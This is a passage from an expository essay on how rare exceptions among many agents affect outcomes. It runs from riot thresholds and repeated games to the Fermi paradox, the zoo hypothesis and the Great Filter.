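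In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that membership of the apocalyptic residual can change. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant part of the residual, so resisting totalitarian movements would shrink it. That may be worth doing for other reasons, but the calculation above suggests the residual would have to shrink by a large factor to make much difference. Bostrom allows that changing or screening people's motives could help more while only a few specialists have access to a technology.

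*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes a rough opposite of that hypothesis, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that we are extremely unlikely ever to reach a technology that makes the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even without better policing or governance. If so, it matters much less how many people would like to destroy the world. Nielsen takes both hypotheses seriously, and imagines a planet with sands of magnesium under an atmosphere of carbon dioxide. Fire would be practically unknown there and would seem impossible until somebody learned enough chemistry to start one, and that fire could burn across the surface. The inhabitants probably couldn't have learned of the danger from their own safe history.

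Other critics mainly oppose the surveillance that Bostrom thinks such a world might need. Hobson and Corry (2023) warn in *Existential security* that a global security elite could pursue its own interests in the name of humanity. According to the forum post, worldwide surveillance would also limit free thought and could make lasting totalitarian rule more likely. These objections to surveillance are serious, but they don't show that a world without it would be safe.

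### "Nobody would do that"

People often answer a warning about a dangerous act by saying that nobody would be foolish or wicked enough to do it. This answer is also a claim about nearly all agents. If eight billion people had access to a weapon, the answer would require about as low an exception rate as the earlier claim about 10 billion agents. Someone who doubts that almost every civilization destroys itself should, for the same reason, doubt that everyone would refrain from using such a weapon.

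The reassurance that people won't misuse dangerous materials is much easier to defend if few have access to them. With only fifty people, careful selection might well make the exception rate low enough. This argument supports restricting access and requires much less faith in human nature.

A physical obstacle, such as the difficulty of producing plutonium, stops almost everyone whatever their motives. It is therefore often much safer to rely on people being unable to cause harm than on their being unwilling to.

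### Exceptions that change what others do

So far, one agent's behaviour has not affected what the others do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people who might riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99.

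The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That makes one rioter, so the person with threshold 1 joins. Now there are two, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting. But if the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would follow the first rioter. A reporter might describe a mob in one case and a lone troublemaker among peaceful citizens in the other, although the two crowds differ by one point in one person's threshold.

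The effect depends on where in the sequence the change occurs. Raising one person's threshold from 50 to 51 stops the riot at 50 people, while raising the last person's from 99 to 100 only keeps that person out. The chain is unusually fragile because each step relies on a single person. If there were 200 people, two at each threshold, raising one person's threshold from 1 to 2 would not change the final size of the riot, because the other person with threshold 1 would still join.

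Differences between people can change the outcome even if their average stays the same. Granovetter also considered crowds of 100 whose thresholds, the number of others each person waits for before rioting, follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, about four people riot. If it is 13, nearly everyone does, because the wider spread adds a few people who need almost no encouragement, and they are enough to bring in the rest.

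Sometimes the mere possibility of an exception is enough to change the outcome. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. If two selfish players play a known number of rounds, both will betray in the last one, so cooperating in the round before earns no reward. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they should betray each other from the start.

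That reasoning requires each player to be certain that the other is selfish. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson, 1982) instead assumes a small probability that a player follows tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. A selfish player now has a reason to imitate tit for tat, because an early betrayal would reveal their selfishness and end the cooperation. The other player also has a reason to cooperate while many rounds remain.

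Kreps and colleagues proved an upper limit on the number of rounds in which either player betrays the other. This limit depends on the payoffs and on the probability that a player is an exception who always plays tit for tat, but not on the length of the game. It holds even if both players are selfish, as long as each thinks the other might be an exception. If the limit were 50 rounds, two selfish players in a 1,000-round game would cooperate in at least 950.

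But the result depends on which kind of exception the players suspect. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed in 1986 that a small chance of some other unusual type of player could support almost any pattern of play in which each player does better than they could guarantee alone. So the work of Kreps and colleagues is a weak basis for predicting cooperation, but it does show that we can't predict constant betrayal just because nearly all players are selfish.

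A minority's influence also depends on how the majority responds. Economists call actions strategic complements when more of an action by some agents gives others a reason to do more of it, and strategic substitutes when it gives them a reason to do less. John Haltiwanger and Michael Waldman compared the two cases in *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality* (1985), using a mix of good and poor forecasters. Under complements, the poor forecasters had an influence disproportionate to their numbers, because the good ones had a reason to follow them. Under substitutes, the good forecasters had the larger influence, because they gained by doing the opposite of the poor ones and so offset their mistakes.

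Two examples show how large the difference can be.

- Ten of 100 shops raise their prices by a dollar. By itself this raises the average price by 10 cents. But if each of the other shops raises its price by 90 cents for every dollar that the average rises, the average ends up 53 cents higher.
- Ten of 100 farmers each plant ten more acres of potatoes. By itself this raises the average by one acre. But if each of the other farmers plants 0.9 acres less for every acre that the average rises, the average ends up only about half an acre higher.

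In *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?* (2006), Colin Camerer and Ernst Fehr explain that a few irrational people can sometimes change the behaviour of a whole market if others gain by copying them. In markets where people gain by doing the opposite of what others do, a few rational people can correct everyone else's errors. An argument that dismisses a minority as too small to matter therefore has to show that the others will not copy it.

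The weakest-link rule produces an especially strong form of copying. Each player's best reply is to match the lowest contribution anyone else makes, as *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) points out. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tested such a game in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). In groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest contribution soon fell to the minimum allowed, and most people lowered theirs to match. Most pairs who played together repeatedly settled on the maximum.

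Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, reached a more hopeful result. Their participants relied on other people's efforts least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. But they moved in turn, so later players could respond to what earlier ones had done. Together the two experiments suggest that people will do their part if they can see others doing theirs, and that a large group whose members can't see each other's choices will probably include someone who doesn't.

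Other agents may also follow a single exception only partway. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models AI laboratories that choose what share of their resources to put into research. If they all race, each devotes 50% to research and the risk of disaster is 75%. If one cuts its share to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction if every laboratory made the same cut.

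### Exceptions that grow

A small group can become a majority without persuading anyone if it grows while the rest of the population shrinks. Suppose 1% of a population increases by 2% a year and the other 99% decreases by 1% a year. The larger group starts at 99 times the size of the smaller, and each year that ratio falls by a factor of 1.02/0.99, or about 1.03. The groups are the same size after ln 99/ln(1.02/0.99) years, or about 154 years.

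If the population starts at eight billion, it falls to about 3.2 billion after 131 years and then begins to rise. After about 227 years it is back at eight billion, and about 90% of people belong to the group that started as 1%. Extrapolating from the average growth rate in the first year, about −0.97%, would have suggested a steady decline towards extinction.

This example assumes that children in the growing group stay in it and have large families too. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) dispute such assumptions in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*. Some children of large families want small families themselves, and a group with many children can still shrink if too few of them continue its way of life.

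Replacement takes about 2.1 children per woman, so a group that gains no converts grows only if the share of children who stay is above 2.1 divided by its number of children per woman. That threshold is 70% for a group with three children per woman and a little over half for a group with four.

A group growing 2% a year multiplies by about 1.8 in a 30-year generation, which takes around 3.8 children per woman if nobody leaves. At that birth rate, the group stops growing if only 55% stay. If 80% stay and those who leave have small families like everyone else, the two groups still become equal in size, but after about 240 years instead of 154.

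Arenberg and colleagues also note that birth rates are falling even in groups with large families and may eventually drop below replacement everywhere, leaving no growing minority. This is the stronger reply because it gives a reason to expect the exceptions to disappear, whereas people leaving a group may only delay its growth.

Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, goes much further and suggests that falling birth rates could explain why we see no alien civilizations. Dougan fits a curve to the world's average number of children per woman and extends it to 1.5 in 2100 and about 1.35 from the 2200s. The population in this forecast peaks at 10.3 billion in 2084, falls to about two billion by 2200 and reaches 10,000 shortly after the year 3000.

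Dougan extends the idea to other planets by giving four reasons why an intelligent species might have few children. It has no predators, its technology keeps infants alive, it can prevent births, and its members have other ways to enjoy a comfortable life. These causes could act on many civilizations, and they make a decline in birth rates fairly plausible. But they don't explain why every group within a civilization would fall below replacement and stay there. Birth control lets people have the number of children they want, so differences in what they want could matter more.

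The forecast leaves out such differences because it follows a single average for the whole world. Dougan puts that average at 2.2 children per woman, with 1.0 in China and 4.5 in Nigeria. Dougan expects the high figures to keep falling, and says that no advanced economy has ever reversed a falling trend. But that evidence is about whole countries, and a minority with large families could persist for a long time before it visibly affected a national average.

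A very small group would be enough to overturn the forecast. If 1,000 people and their descendants increased by 2% a year, they would number ten billion in about 814 years, before Dougan's forecast reaches 10,000. Eight centuries of such growth may be unlikely, but the group would only have to replace itself to prevent extinction.

A low birth rate removes only the groups that have one, so depopulation can explain by itself why we detect no other civilizations only if every lasting group in every civilization dwindles, and none expands to other stars first. Dougan adds that the machines these civilizations leave behind must all stop working too. Dougan also argues that assuming universal depopulation is no more speculative than assuming that advanced civilizations destroy themselves with nuclear weapons. But a large enough war could remove all of a civilization's groups together, because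 it would kill people whether or not they wanted it.

### Conditions for exceptions to matter

What happens to an exception depends on the following conditions.

- Exceptions spread when others gain by copying them and each new participant is enough to bring in another. They also spread when they reproduce faster than the rest and keep enough of their descendants.
- One exception can decide the outcome without spreading if a single act is enough and the others can't protect themselves separately.
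- A group absorbs exceptions when only the total counts and they are few, or when others gain by doing the opposite.
- Others can suppress exceptions when they can identify them in time and have the power to stop them. This is easier if few agents have access to the means of causing harm, and it has to work every time if one failure is enough.

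## Explaining the silent sky by the behaviour of civilizations

In 1950, during a conversation at Los Alamos, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was. He was talking about other civilizations.

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, turned the question into an argument with three premises.

- Travel between the stars is possible.
- Settling the whole Galaxy takes a short time compared with the Galaxy's age.
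- Nobody from another star lives on Earth now.

Hart concluded that we are probably the first civilization in the Galaxy, and that if there are any others, they are few and have never taken up interstellar travel.

### Why they should be here

On the first premise, Hart calculated that a ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light would reach Sirius, one of the nearest stars, in 88 years. The crew could sleep through the voyage, or their descendants could complete it. A fusion-powered ship would need about nine times its own weight in fuel. Nobody has built such a ship, but Wright and colleagues point out that the probes now leaving the Solar System are fast enough to cover the distance to the nearest stars in about 100,000 years.

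For the second premise, Hart imagined a civilization that sends expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, after which each colony does the same. At a tenth of the speed of light, the frontier would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that if each colony paused for as long as a voyage takes. If others are still on their way, the first travellers must have set out within the last two million years. Since the Galaxy is about ten billion years old, it would be a remarkable coincidence for them to have left just before we appeared.

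The premise holds even if ships are much slower. Wright and colleagues assumed that ships are a thousand times slower than Hart's, that each colony launches one every 10,000 years, and that nobody improves the technology. Stars drift past one another at about the speed of these ships, so new stars keep coming within range, and settled stars carry their colonies to other parts of the Galaxy. Colonies still fill the Galaxy in 100 million to a billion years, at most a tenth of its age.

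The third premise is secure for settlers but less so for small machines. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, note that a probe up to ten metres across could be in the asteroid belt without our having noticed it. The premise also extends into the past, because if anyone had taken over Earth in the last few billion years, we would probably not have evolved.

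### Every civilization, at every stage

Many explanations of the silence hold that other civilizations could have come but chose not to. Perhaps they prefer contemplation to travel, destroy themselves first, or keep Earth as a nature reserve. Hart objected that such an explanation has to hold for every civilization, at every stage of its history. Even if a preference for contemplation kept the inhabitants of a planet of Vega at home in 600,000 BC, it wouldn't explain why they stayed there in every millennium since, or why nobody came from Procyon, Sirius or Altair.

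Hart's argument requires only one civilization that travels, while an explanation based on behaviour must hold for nearly all of them. But Hart also assumes that the travelling civilization's colonies will keep founding others, which is open to doubt.

Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, shows how many civilizations a behavioural explanation might have to cover. The Drake equation estimates how many civilizations exist now by multiplying the star formation rate, the average lifetime of a civilization, and several other factors, such as the fraction of stars with planets. Crawford sets everything except the lifetime to 1, so one civilization arises every year. If each lasts 1,000 years, about 1,000 exist now and the nearest is probably thousands of light-years away, so it isn't surprising that radio searches have found nothing. But about ten billion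 would have arisen over the Galaxy's history, and roughly one star in ten would have had one.

This estimate is deliberately optimistic, and Crawford doubts that it is anywhere near right. If one of the factors is a millionth instead of 1, the total is only 10,000. Even then, by the earlier formula for independent agents, a behavioural explanation has at least an even chance of holding only if no more than about 7 in 100,000 civilizations would ever expand. If only two or three civilizations have ever arisen, they might easily all have stayed at home, but then, as Wright and colleagues say, the rarity of civilizations explains most of the silence.

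Shkurko (2024), in *The social science perspective on the Fermi paradox*, considers shared motives the least plausible kind of explanation, because human goals vary so much between and within societies. In a varied population, someone will almost certainly do anything that one person can do alone. Shkurko adds that variety may make a project less likely if it requires most of a population to cooperate for centuries. The first starship could be such a project, which makes it somewhat more plausible that every civilization stays home. But as a society grows richer, smaller groups can afford such projects.

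Wright and colleagues gave the name "monocultural fallacy" to a mistake that Hart had identified. The mistake is assuming that a behaviour that might well describe one culture of one species describes every culture of every species in the Galaxy, without exception. Treating a whole species as one culture is part of the same mistake. Europeans before the fifteenth century generally had little interest in crossing the Atlantic, but some crossed it anyway. Settlements around different stars would have even less in common, because messages between them could take longer than a lifetime.

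It is a mistake to assume uniform behaviour without giving a cause that would produce it. "Fallacy" is a slightly strong word for this, since uniform behaviour is possible.

Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, discusses a related requirement called non-exclusivity, which goes back to a 1983 review by David Brin and favours explanations with few independent causes. If every civilization destroys itself in its own nuclear war, the silence has as many causes as there were civilizations, and Ćirković calls this a "soft" explanation. A gamma-ray burst, an intense flash of radiation, might set back life across a large part of the Galaxy, so an explanation based on such bursts needs far fewer causes and is "hard".

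A common cause would satisfy non-exclusivity and would also answer the charge of monocultural thinking, provided that it allowed no exceptions. But the two tests can give different results, because non-exclusivity only ranks explanations, and a soft one could still be the best available. A hard explanation may also not reach far enough. A gamma-ray burst, for example, can sterilize planets only within several thousand light-years.

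### Leaving Earth alone

John Ball proposed the zoo hypothesis in 1973. It holds that other civilizations know about Earth and avoid contact with it. Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis*, argues that this could work only if just one civilization is within reach of us or if all of them obey the same rule, which a single message or spacecraft would break. The second case requires a "uniformity of motive", meaning that civilizations which evolved separately all want Earth left alone, or at least behave as if they did.

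The zoo hypothesis requires more of civilizations than staying at home does, because they may have settled thousands of planets and must hide them all. Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024) quotes several reasons to think that concealment would be difficult. For example, industry gives off waste heat, and spacecraft leave debris that drifts between the stars.

A shared motive might come from the first civilization to arise. In 2011 Hair argued that this civilization could have had the Galaxy to itself for up to 300 million years and could then have shaped each newcomer's culture. Forgan replied that influence cannot travel faster than light. For each civilization and the next one to arise, he compared the time between them with the distance between them:

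H = (speed of light × time between arrivals)² − distance²

If the time between the emergence of two civilizations is longer than a signal takes to travel between them, the earlier one's signal can arrive before the later one is able to receive it, so the later one develops under its influence. If the time is shorter, the later one develops its own culture first. For example, two civilizations 30,000 light-years apart must arise at least 30,000 years apart for the first to influence the second from the start.

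Forgan placed 100, 1,000 or 10,000 civilizations at random in a ring between about 23,000 and 29,000 light-years from the Galaxy's centre, and drew their arrival times from a bell curve. He ran each of five versions 10,000 times, and also used 30 runs of a more detailed model of the Galaxy's stars and planets. H repeatedly fell below zero. Forgan concluded that civilizations would not hand down a single culture through the whole Galaxy, even if they were rare.

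These results probably exaggerate the number of breaks. Forgan measures distance in kiloparsecs, each about 3,260 light-years, and says that an H of 2,000 gives the earlier civilization about 50 million years to send signals before the next can receive them. The square root of 2,000 is about 45, and light crosses 45 kiloparsecs in about 150,000 years. Signals in the simulations therefore seem to travel hundreds of times too slowly. A rough calculation using the true speed of light, for the same ring and arrival times with a standard deviation of 1.5 billion years, gives these figures.

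| Number of civilizations | Average time between arrivals at the busiest period | Expected breaks in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38 million years | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 4 million years | 6 |
| 10,000 | 400,000 years | About 600 |

With 10,000 civilizations, the chain still breaks hundreds of times. With 100, light is almost always fast enough, but a civilization has to last for tens of millions of years to pass anything on to the next. A break lasts at most 59,000 years, the longest light can take to cross the ring, but that is ample time for a newcomer to send a message towards Earth or to form views that it won't give up later.

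In *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (2016), Forgan simulated how many separate groups civilizations would form. The first civilization leads a group, and a later one joins if the leader's signal could reach it before it arose and if their lifetimes allow them to communicate. The earliest civilization left out starts a second group, and so on. Forgan ran 30 simulations for each combination of settings.

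The number of groups depended heavily on timing. When civilizations lasted an average of 100,000 years and their arrival times had a standard deviation of a million years, more than 1,000 civilizations formed only about three groups. When the standard deviation was 100 million years, each civilization formed its own group unless there were more than 300. A single group formed only if civilizations lasted a long time and arose close together in time. Forgan gives the average lifetime required as about 250,000 years in one passage and several million in another, so the overall pattern is more reliable than either figure. He doubts that so many civilizations would arise so close together, since no known process could synchronize evolution across the Galaxy.

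Forgan allows that Earth may lie in a region controlled by one group that favours non-contact. Fewer civilizations would then have to agree, but the group would have to keep all others out or persuade them to stay away. Its neighbours would also keep changing, because stars orbit the Galaxy's centre at different rates.

### The zoo hypothesis or nothing

Crawford and Schulze-Makuch conclude in *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations down to the zoo hypothesis or nothing?* (2024) that only two explanations of the silence remain. Either technological civilizations are extremely rare or absent in the Galaxy, or they are hiding from us. In his 2026 paper, Crawford doubts the second explanation because he sees no reason why many civilizations would all follow the same rules. He therefore thinks that civilizations are rare, probably because some biological step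 towards them is very unlikely. Schulze-Makuch leans towards the second explanation, known as the zoo hypothesis. He writes in Big Think that he and Crawford have bet a bottle of whiskey on whether convincing evidence of technological life elsewhere will turn up within 15 years.

In the same article, Schulze-Makuch rejects the idea that civilizations destroy themselves or stay at home, since it would have to be true of every civilization. He admits that the zoo hypothesis has the same problem. Its one advantage is that some civilizations might force the others to obey a rule against contacting Earth, whereas it is hard to see who would force them all to devote themselves to contemplation.

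Crawford proposes a test that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Mining and construction in space would produce microscopic specks of unusual alloys, and starlight would push some of them into interstellar space. Even a civilization trying to hide from us might be unable to stop these specks from drifting into the Solar System, where we could look for them in lunar soil. Finding any would show that other civilizations have existed, and the number might indicate how common they were. If we found none, that would suggest civilizations are rare, but only if we knew roughly how much debris to expect.

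### A rule that one civilization enforces

One reply to the problem of agreement is that an early civilization set the rules for all later ones. Centauri Dreams describes this idea, which Ronald Bracewell called a "pre-emptive civilization". Forgan likewise thinks that if the zoo hypothesis is true, someone probably imposed the policy by political or military means.

Under enforcement, civilizations don't need to share a motive, as long as they obey. Enforcement is also more credible than billions of separate decisions to leave Earth alone, because it is a single common cause. But the enforcer itself must then act uniformly, keeping the same policy for perhaps billions of years and missing no serious violation. Its outposts would be thousands of light-years apart, and Wright and colleagues argue that no single culture could hold together over such distances. The outposts might well come to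 disagree about Earth.

Amri Wandel has suggested that other civilizations may care only about planets with technology, in which case they have had a reason to hide from us for a few thousand years at most. Agreeing to hide for that long is much easier, but the explanation requires every civilization to have ignored life on Earth for billions of years before that. Schulze-Makuch objects that humans would be excited to visit any planet with life, and just one other species with the same curiosity would undermine Wandel's explanation.

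### Limits that every civilization meets

If a physical limit made interstellar travel impossible, Hart's argument would fail at its first premise and nobody's motives would matter.

Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, proposes a milder limit, in which technology levels off not far above our own, with no new physics to exploit. The Galaxy contains a modest number of civilizations near that level, perhaps 100,000. In this scenario, none can build structures large enough to capture most of a star's light, or see much point in doing so, and none runs a powerful radio beacon for millions of years. This gives a good reason for civilizations to look alike from a distance, since they don't have to agree to avoid using an ability that none of them can acquire.

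The limit still allows slow travel, and Corbet accepts that even present technology might reach the nearest stars. The argument therefore requires every civilization either to send out no self-replicating probes or to stop early, which Corbet identifies as perhaps its weakest part. Corbet suggests that civilizations lose interest. After meeting about 100 others at much the same level, a civilization might decide that another meeting isn't worth the wait, or the risk that its probes will turn dangerous. If its probes spread at a thousandth of the speed of light, it would reach this point after about two million years, having explored about 0.1% of the Galaxy.

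A thousand civilizations that each explored a different 0.1% of the Galaxy would cover all of it, and Corbet's scenario has 100,000. So even if boredom stopped each civilization from exploring everywhere, most places, including the Solar System, would still have had visitors. Corbet also suggests that civilizations pick up one another's stray radio signals and so never bother to send probes. This avoids the problem but again requires nearly all of them to make the same choice.

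Choosing differently may also take few resources. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, calculates that accelerating a ten-kilogram probe to 1% of the speed of light takes 12.5 gigawatt-hours, not counting losses. Ivliev argues that once a civilization has automated industry in space, sending such probes becomes so useful and inexpensive that not every civilization would refuse. The argument extrapolates a long way from present technology, but it needs only one civilization to launch probes.

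### Growth that doesn't last

Haqq-Misra and Baum question a different part of Hart's argument, the assumption that a civilization keeps expanding. On Earth, populations that grow exponentially tend to run out of resources. They may then collapse, as the population of Easter Island is thought to have done, or settle into slower growth. If the same holds elsewhere, the Galaxy could contain slow-growing civilizations that haven't reached us and the remains of fast-growing ones that collapsed.

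Haqq-Misra and Baum's explanation allows civilizations to differ in many ways. They infer only that no civilization has sustained exponential expansion, not that no other civilizations exist.

Wright and colleagues reply that stable populations can still spread. In their slow model, a colony needs to launch only one ship every 10,000 years, which requires no growth in its population or energy use. Small groups of Europeans founded colonies for many political and social reasons before Europe ran out of room. A limit on growth therefore explains the silence only if sustainable civilizations also hardly ever send out settlers, which the limit alone gives no reason to expect.

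Explaining the silence by collapse has a similar difficulty. Settlements around different stars would have largely separate economies, so a shortage in one would not bring down the rest. For a civilization to have filled the Galaxy and then vanished, every settlement must have failed, and those nearest us must have left nothing that we have noticed. Haqq-Misra and Baum give reason to think a typical civilization is less likely to fill the Galaxy, but their explanation still requires every settlement of any civilization that did so to have met the same end.

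### Settlement that leaves gaps

Geoffrey Landis proposed in 1998 that settlement might spread like water through porous rock, which can leave dry pockets behind. Percolation theory is the mathematical study of such spreading. In Landis's model, each colony has a fixed number of neighbouring stars within reach and a fixed probability of being the kind that founds further colonies. The other colonies never expand.

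*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) explains that the outcome depends on whether the probability that a colony keeps expanding is above a critical value. On a simple cubic grid, where each star has six neighbours, that value is about 31%. Below it, colonies that have stopped expanding eventually surround all the others, and settlement ends. Above it, settlement can go on indefinitely, but colonies that don't expand may still enclose regions that nobody ever enters, and Earth might be in one of them.

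The model allows far more variety than the other explanations. A civilization can travel widely, and some of its colonies can be enthusiastic settlers while others have no interest. But to explain the silence, the probability that a colony expands must be below the critical value for virtually every civilization, and there must be few enough civilizations that their territories don't fill the Galaxy between them. This requires less uniformity than an explanation in which nobody travels at all, but a single species with more persistent colonists would still be an exception.

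If the probability is above the critical value, no such agreement about rates is necessary, but the gaps have to last. *Quantifying the Fermi paradox in the local Solar neighborhood* (2014) reports that they disappear if colonies that have stopped expanding can start again, or can die out and leave room for their neighbours. Hart's objection about Vega applies here too, because the model assumes that a colony's attitude never changes. The gaps may also be small. In one version of the model, in which each star has 26 neighbours, they were no more than 30 light-years across.

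*Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) adds that colonies in contact with one another would notice an unexplored region and could send more probes there. Stars also move, so colonies would drift into an empty region even if nobody set out to fill it.

More elaborate models answer part of this criticism. Jonathan Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues included the motion of stars in a 2019 study and, according to *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox* (2020), still found that clusters of settled systems could coexist with nearly empty regions. This is the best explanation of how the Galaxy could have many different civilizations but no visitors here, because it doesn't require them to agree about Earth. However, settlement must be limited enough everywhere for gaps to persist, and Earth must have been in a gap throughout the period from which we could recognize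 visitors' traces. A civilization with much longer-range ships or much longer-lasting colonies might still fill the gaps.

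## The Great Filter and what it says about our own future

The absence of visible alien civilizations may also bear on humanity's future. *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) argues that something must stop nearly all lifeless matter from giving rise to a civilization that spreads visibly between the stars. The Great Filter is the step or steps on that path that almost nothing gets past. It could lie among the steps humanity has already taken or among those still to come.

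Hanson reasoned as follows.

- Life spreads into every niche it can reach, and a few willing individuals are enough to start. Once our descendants can settle other stars, some of them probably will, even if most prefer to stay at home.
- Settlers would change their surroundings in ways that we could see from far away, for instance by surrounding stars with solar collectors.
- Nothing we see among a billion trillion stars looks changed in this way.
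- At least one step towards such an expansion must therefore be much less likely than it seems.

Hanson's steps are, in order, a suitable star system, self-copying molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals, our present stage and expansion. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) considers the genetic code and symbolic language as candidates for the filter. The conclusion is that if the steps behind us were easy, the ones ahead must be hard. This applies to the whole path, so the list doesn't have to be complete.

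Hanson rejected behavioural explanations because they assume nearly uniform behaviour without giving a cause for it, an error known as the monocultural fallacy.

### Early and late filters

If the filter is early, life rarely starts or rarely gets as far as intelligence, and humanity has already been lucky. If it is late, many civilizations reach our stage, but nearly all of them die out or never expand for some other reason.

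In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) hopes that Mars is lifeless. If life had started independently on two planets of one solar system, it would presumably have started millions of times in the Galaxy. The origin of life could then hardly be the filter, and a filter ahead of us would become more likely. Vertebrate fossils would be much worse news than bacteria, because they would rule out most of the steps behind us as the filter.

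Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that the filter is the origin of life, a 30% chance that it is a later step in our past, and a 10% chance that it lies ahead. Finding bacteria on Mars that arose independently of life on Earth would rule out the first possibility and raise the chance that the filter lies ahead from 10% to 25%. The evolution of complex cells would still be a good candidate for a filter in our past. Bostrom notes that they took about 1.8 billion years to evolve from simple ones, and as far as anyone knows did so only once. If life had instead spread from one planet to the other, Hanson says, we would know little more than before.

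Life's early appearance on Earth doesn't show that life starts easily, if we could only have been here to notice it after every step leading to us had succeeded in time. Hanson compares our history to picking five locks within an hour, when the locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases where all five open in time, the three hardest take about 12 to 15 minutes each. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) likewise concludes that life's early start does not rule out its being very rare.

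Bostrom argues that a late filter must destroy virtually all advanced civilizations. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are poor candidates because some civilizations would be lucky enough to escape them. A collapse followed by recovery would not be enough either, since a delay of a few thousand years hardly matters on a planet that may be billions of years older than ours. The most likely candidate is a technology that virtually every civilization discovers and almost none survives. Such a technology would be a common cause of their destruction, but nobody has identified one that is known to be so deadly.

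### If a million civilizations reached our stage

Suppose a million civilizations in the Galaxy reached our stage, each had the same independent chance of failing, and we could see any that survived and expanded.

| Share that fail | Expected survivors | Chance that there are none |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | Effectively zero |
| 99% | 10,000 | Effectively zero |
| 99.99% | 100 | Effectively zero |
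| 99.9999% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.99999% | 0.1 | 90% |

Silence has an even chance only if no more than about 7 civilizations in 10 million survive. A 99% risk would be terrible for humanity, but it would leave too many surviving civilizations to explain the silence.

The silence therefore gives us almost no reason to believe in a 99% risk rather than a 50% risk. If we knew that a million civilizations had reached our stage, the silence would rule out both figures. We don't know that, so the natural conclusion is that far fewer did.

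The silence is then only weak evidence about the risk. Suppose the expected number of civilizations at our stage is equally likely to fall in any of the twenty orders of magnitude from 10⁻¹⁴ to a million. Silence is about 70% likely if half of them fail, and about 79% likely if 99% do. Someone who had thought these two failure rates equally likely would now give the higher one a probability of 53%. If the higher rate were instead so high that only one civilization in ten million survived, its probability would still rise only from 50% to 59%.

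We would also learn less about our own danger from finding a survivor than we might hope. If astronomers saw one civilization that had expanded, they would refute the claim that nobody gets through and have no silence left to explain. But humanity could still face a 99% risk, since that risk would leave 10,000 survivors out of a million civilizations. According to Hanson, signals from a civilization at our own stage would be bad news, because they would show that the steps behind us were easier than we had thought.

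Hanson illustrates the Great Filter with eleven steps, each with about a 1% chance of success: nine in biology, one for finding the right star and planet, and one for humanity not destroying itself soon. Together they allow one success in 10²² attempts, and the 99% risk that we destroy ourselves soon accounts for only two of those 22 orders of magnitude. Hanson thinks most of the filter probably lies in biology. He adds that even if only one world in a million avoided nuclear war or ecological disaster, most of the filter would remain unexplained.

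A modest risk can produce nearly uniform failure if it continues for long enough. In an example from *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), half of all civilizations die out within 700 years, which is a risk of about one in a thousand each year. After 56,000 years, only one in 10²⁴ survives. For this to happen, every civilization must remain exposed to the risk, but they don't need to share a motive. About 37% of civilizations would survive the first thousand years. If each of these then spread out enough that no single accident could destroy it, about 370,000 out of a million would survive. Survival would fall to 7 in 10 million only if every civilization lived with the same risk for about 14,000 years.

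### Perhaps there was nobody to fail

Sandberg and colleagues ask how many civilizations we should expect. They begin with a simplified case in which nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2, multiply to give the chance of intelligent life around a star. If every factor is set to its average, 0.1, that chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and an empty one is practically impossible. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because several low values sometimes multiply to a tiny number.

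They then do the same with the Drake equation, using a range of values for each factor. The widest is for the rate at which life starts on a suitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The mean number of detectable civilizations in the Galaxy is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. Before taking the silence into account, they find a 52% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

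The silence raises these figures to between 53% and 99.6% for the Galaxy and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe. The low ends come from the failure to find signals from a sample of stars, and the high ends come from the absence of any interstellar settlement.

Sandberg and colleagues consider pessimism based on the silence unfounded because new evidence changes the least certain estimates most. Their median estimate of the chance that life starts falls by a factor of between about 7 and 10³⁷, depending on which observation they use. Their median estimate of how long a civilization lasts falls by about half at most. The silence is therefore strong evidence that life is rare but very weak evidence that we will soon die out.

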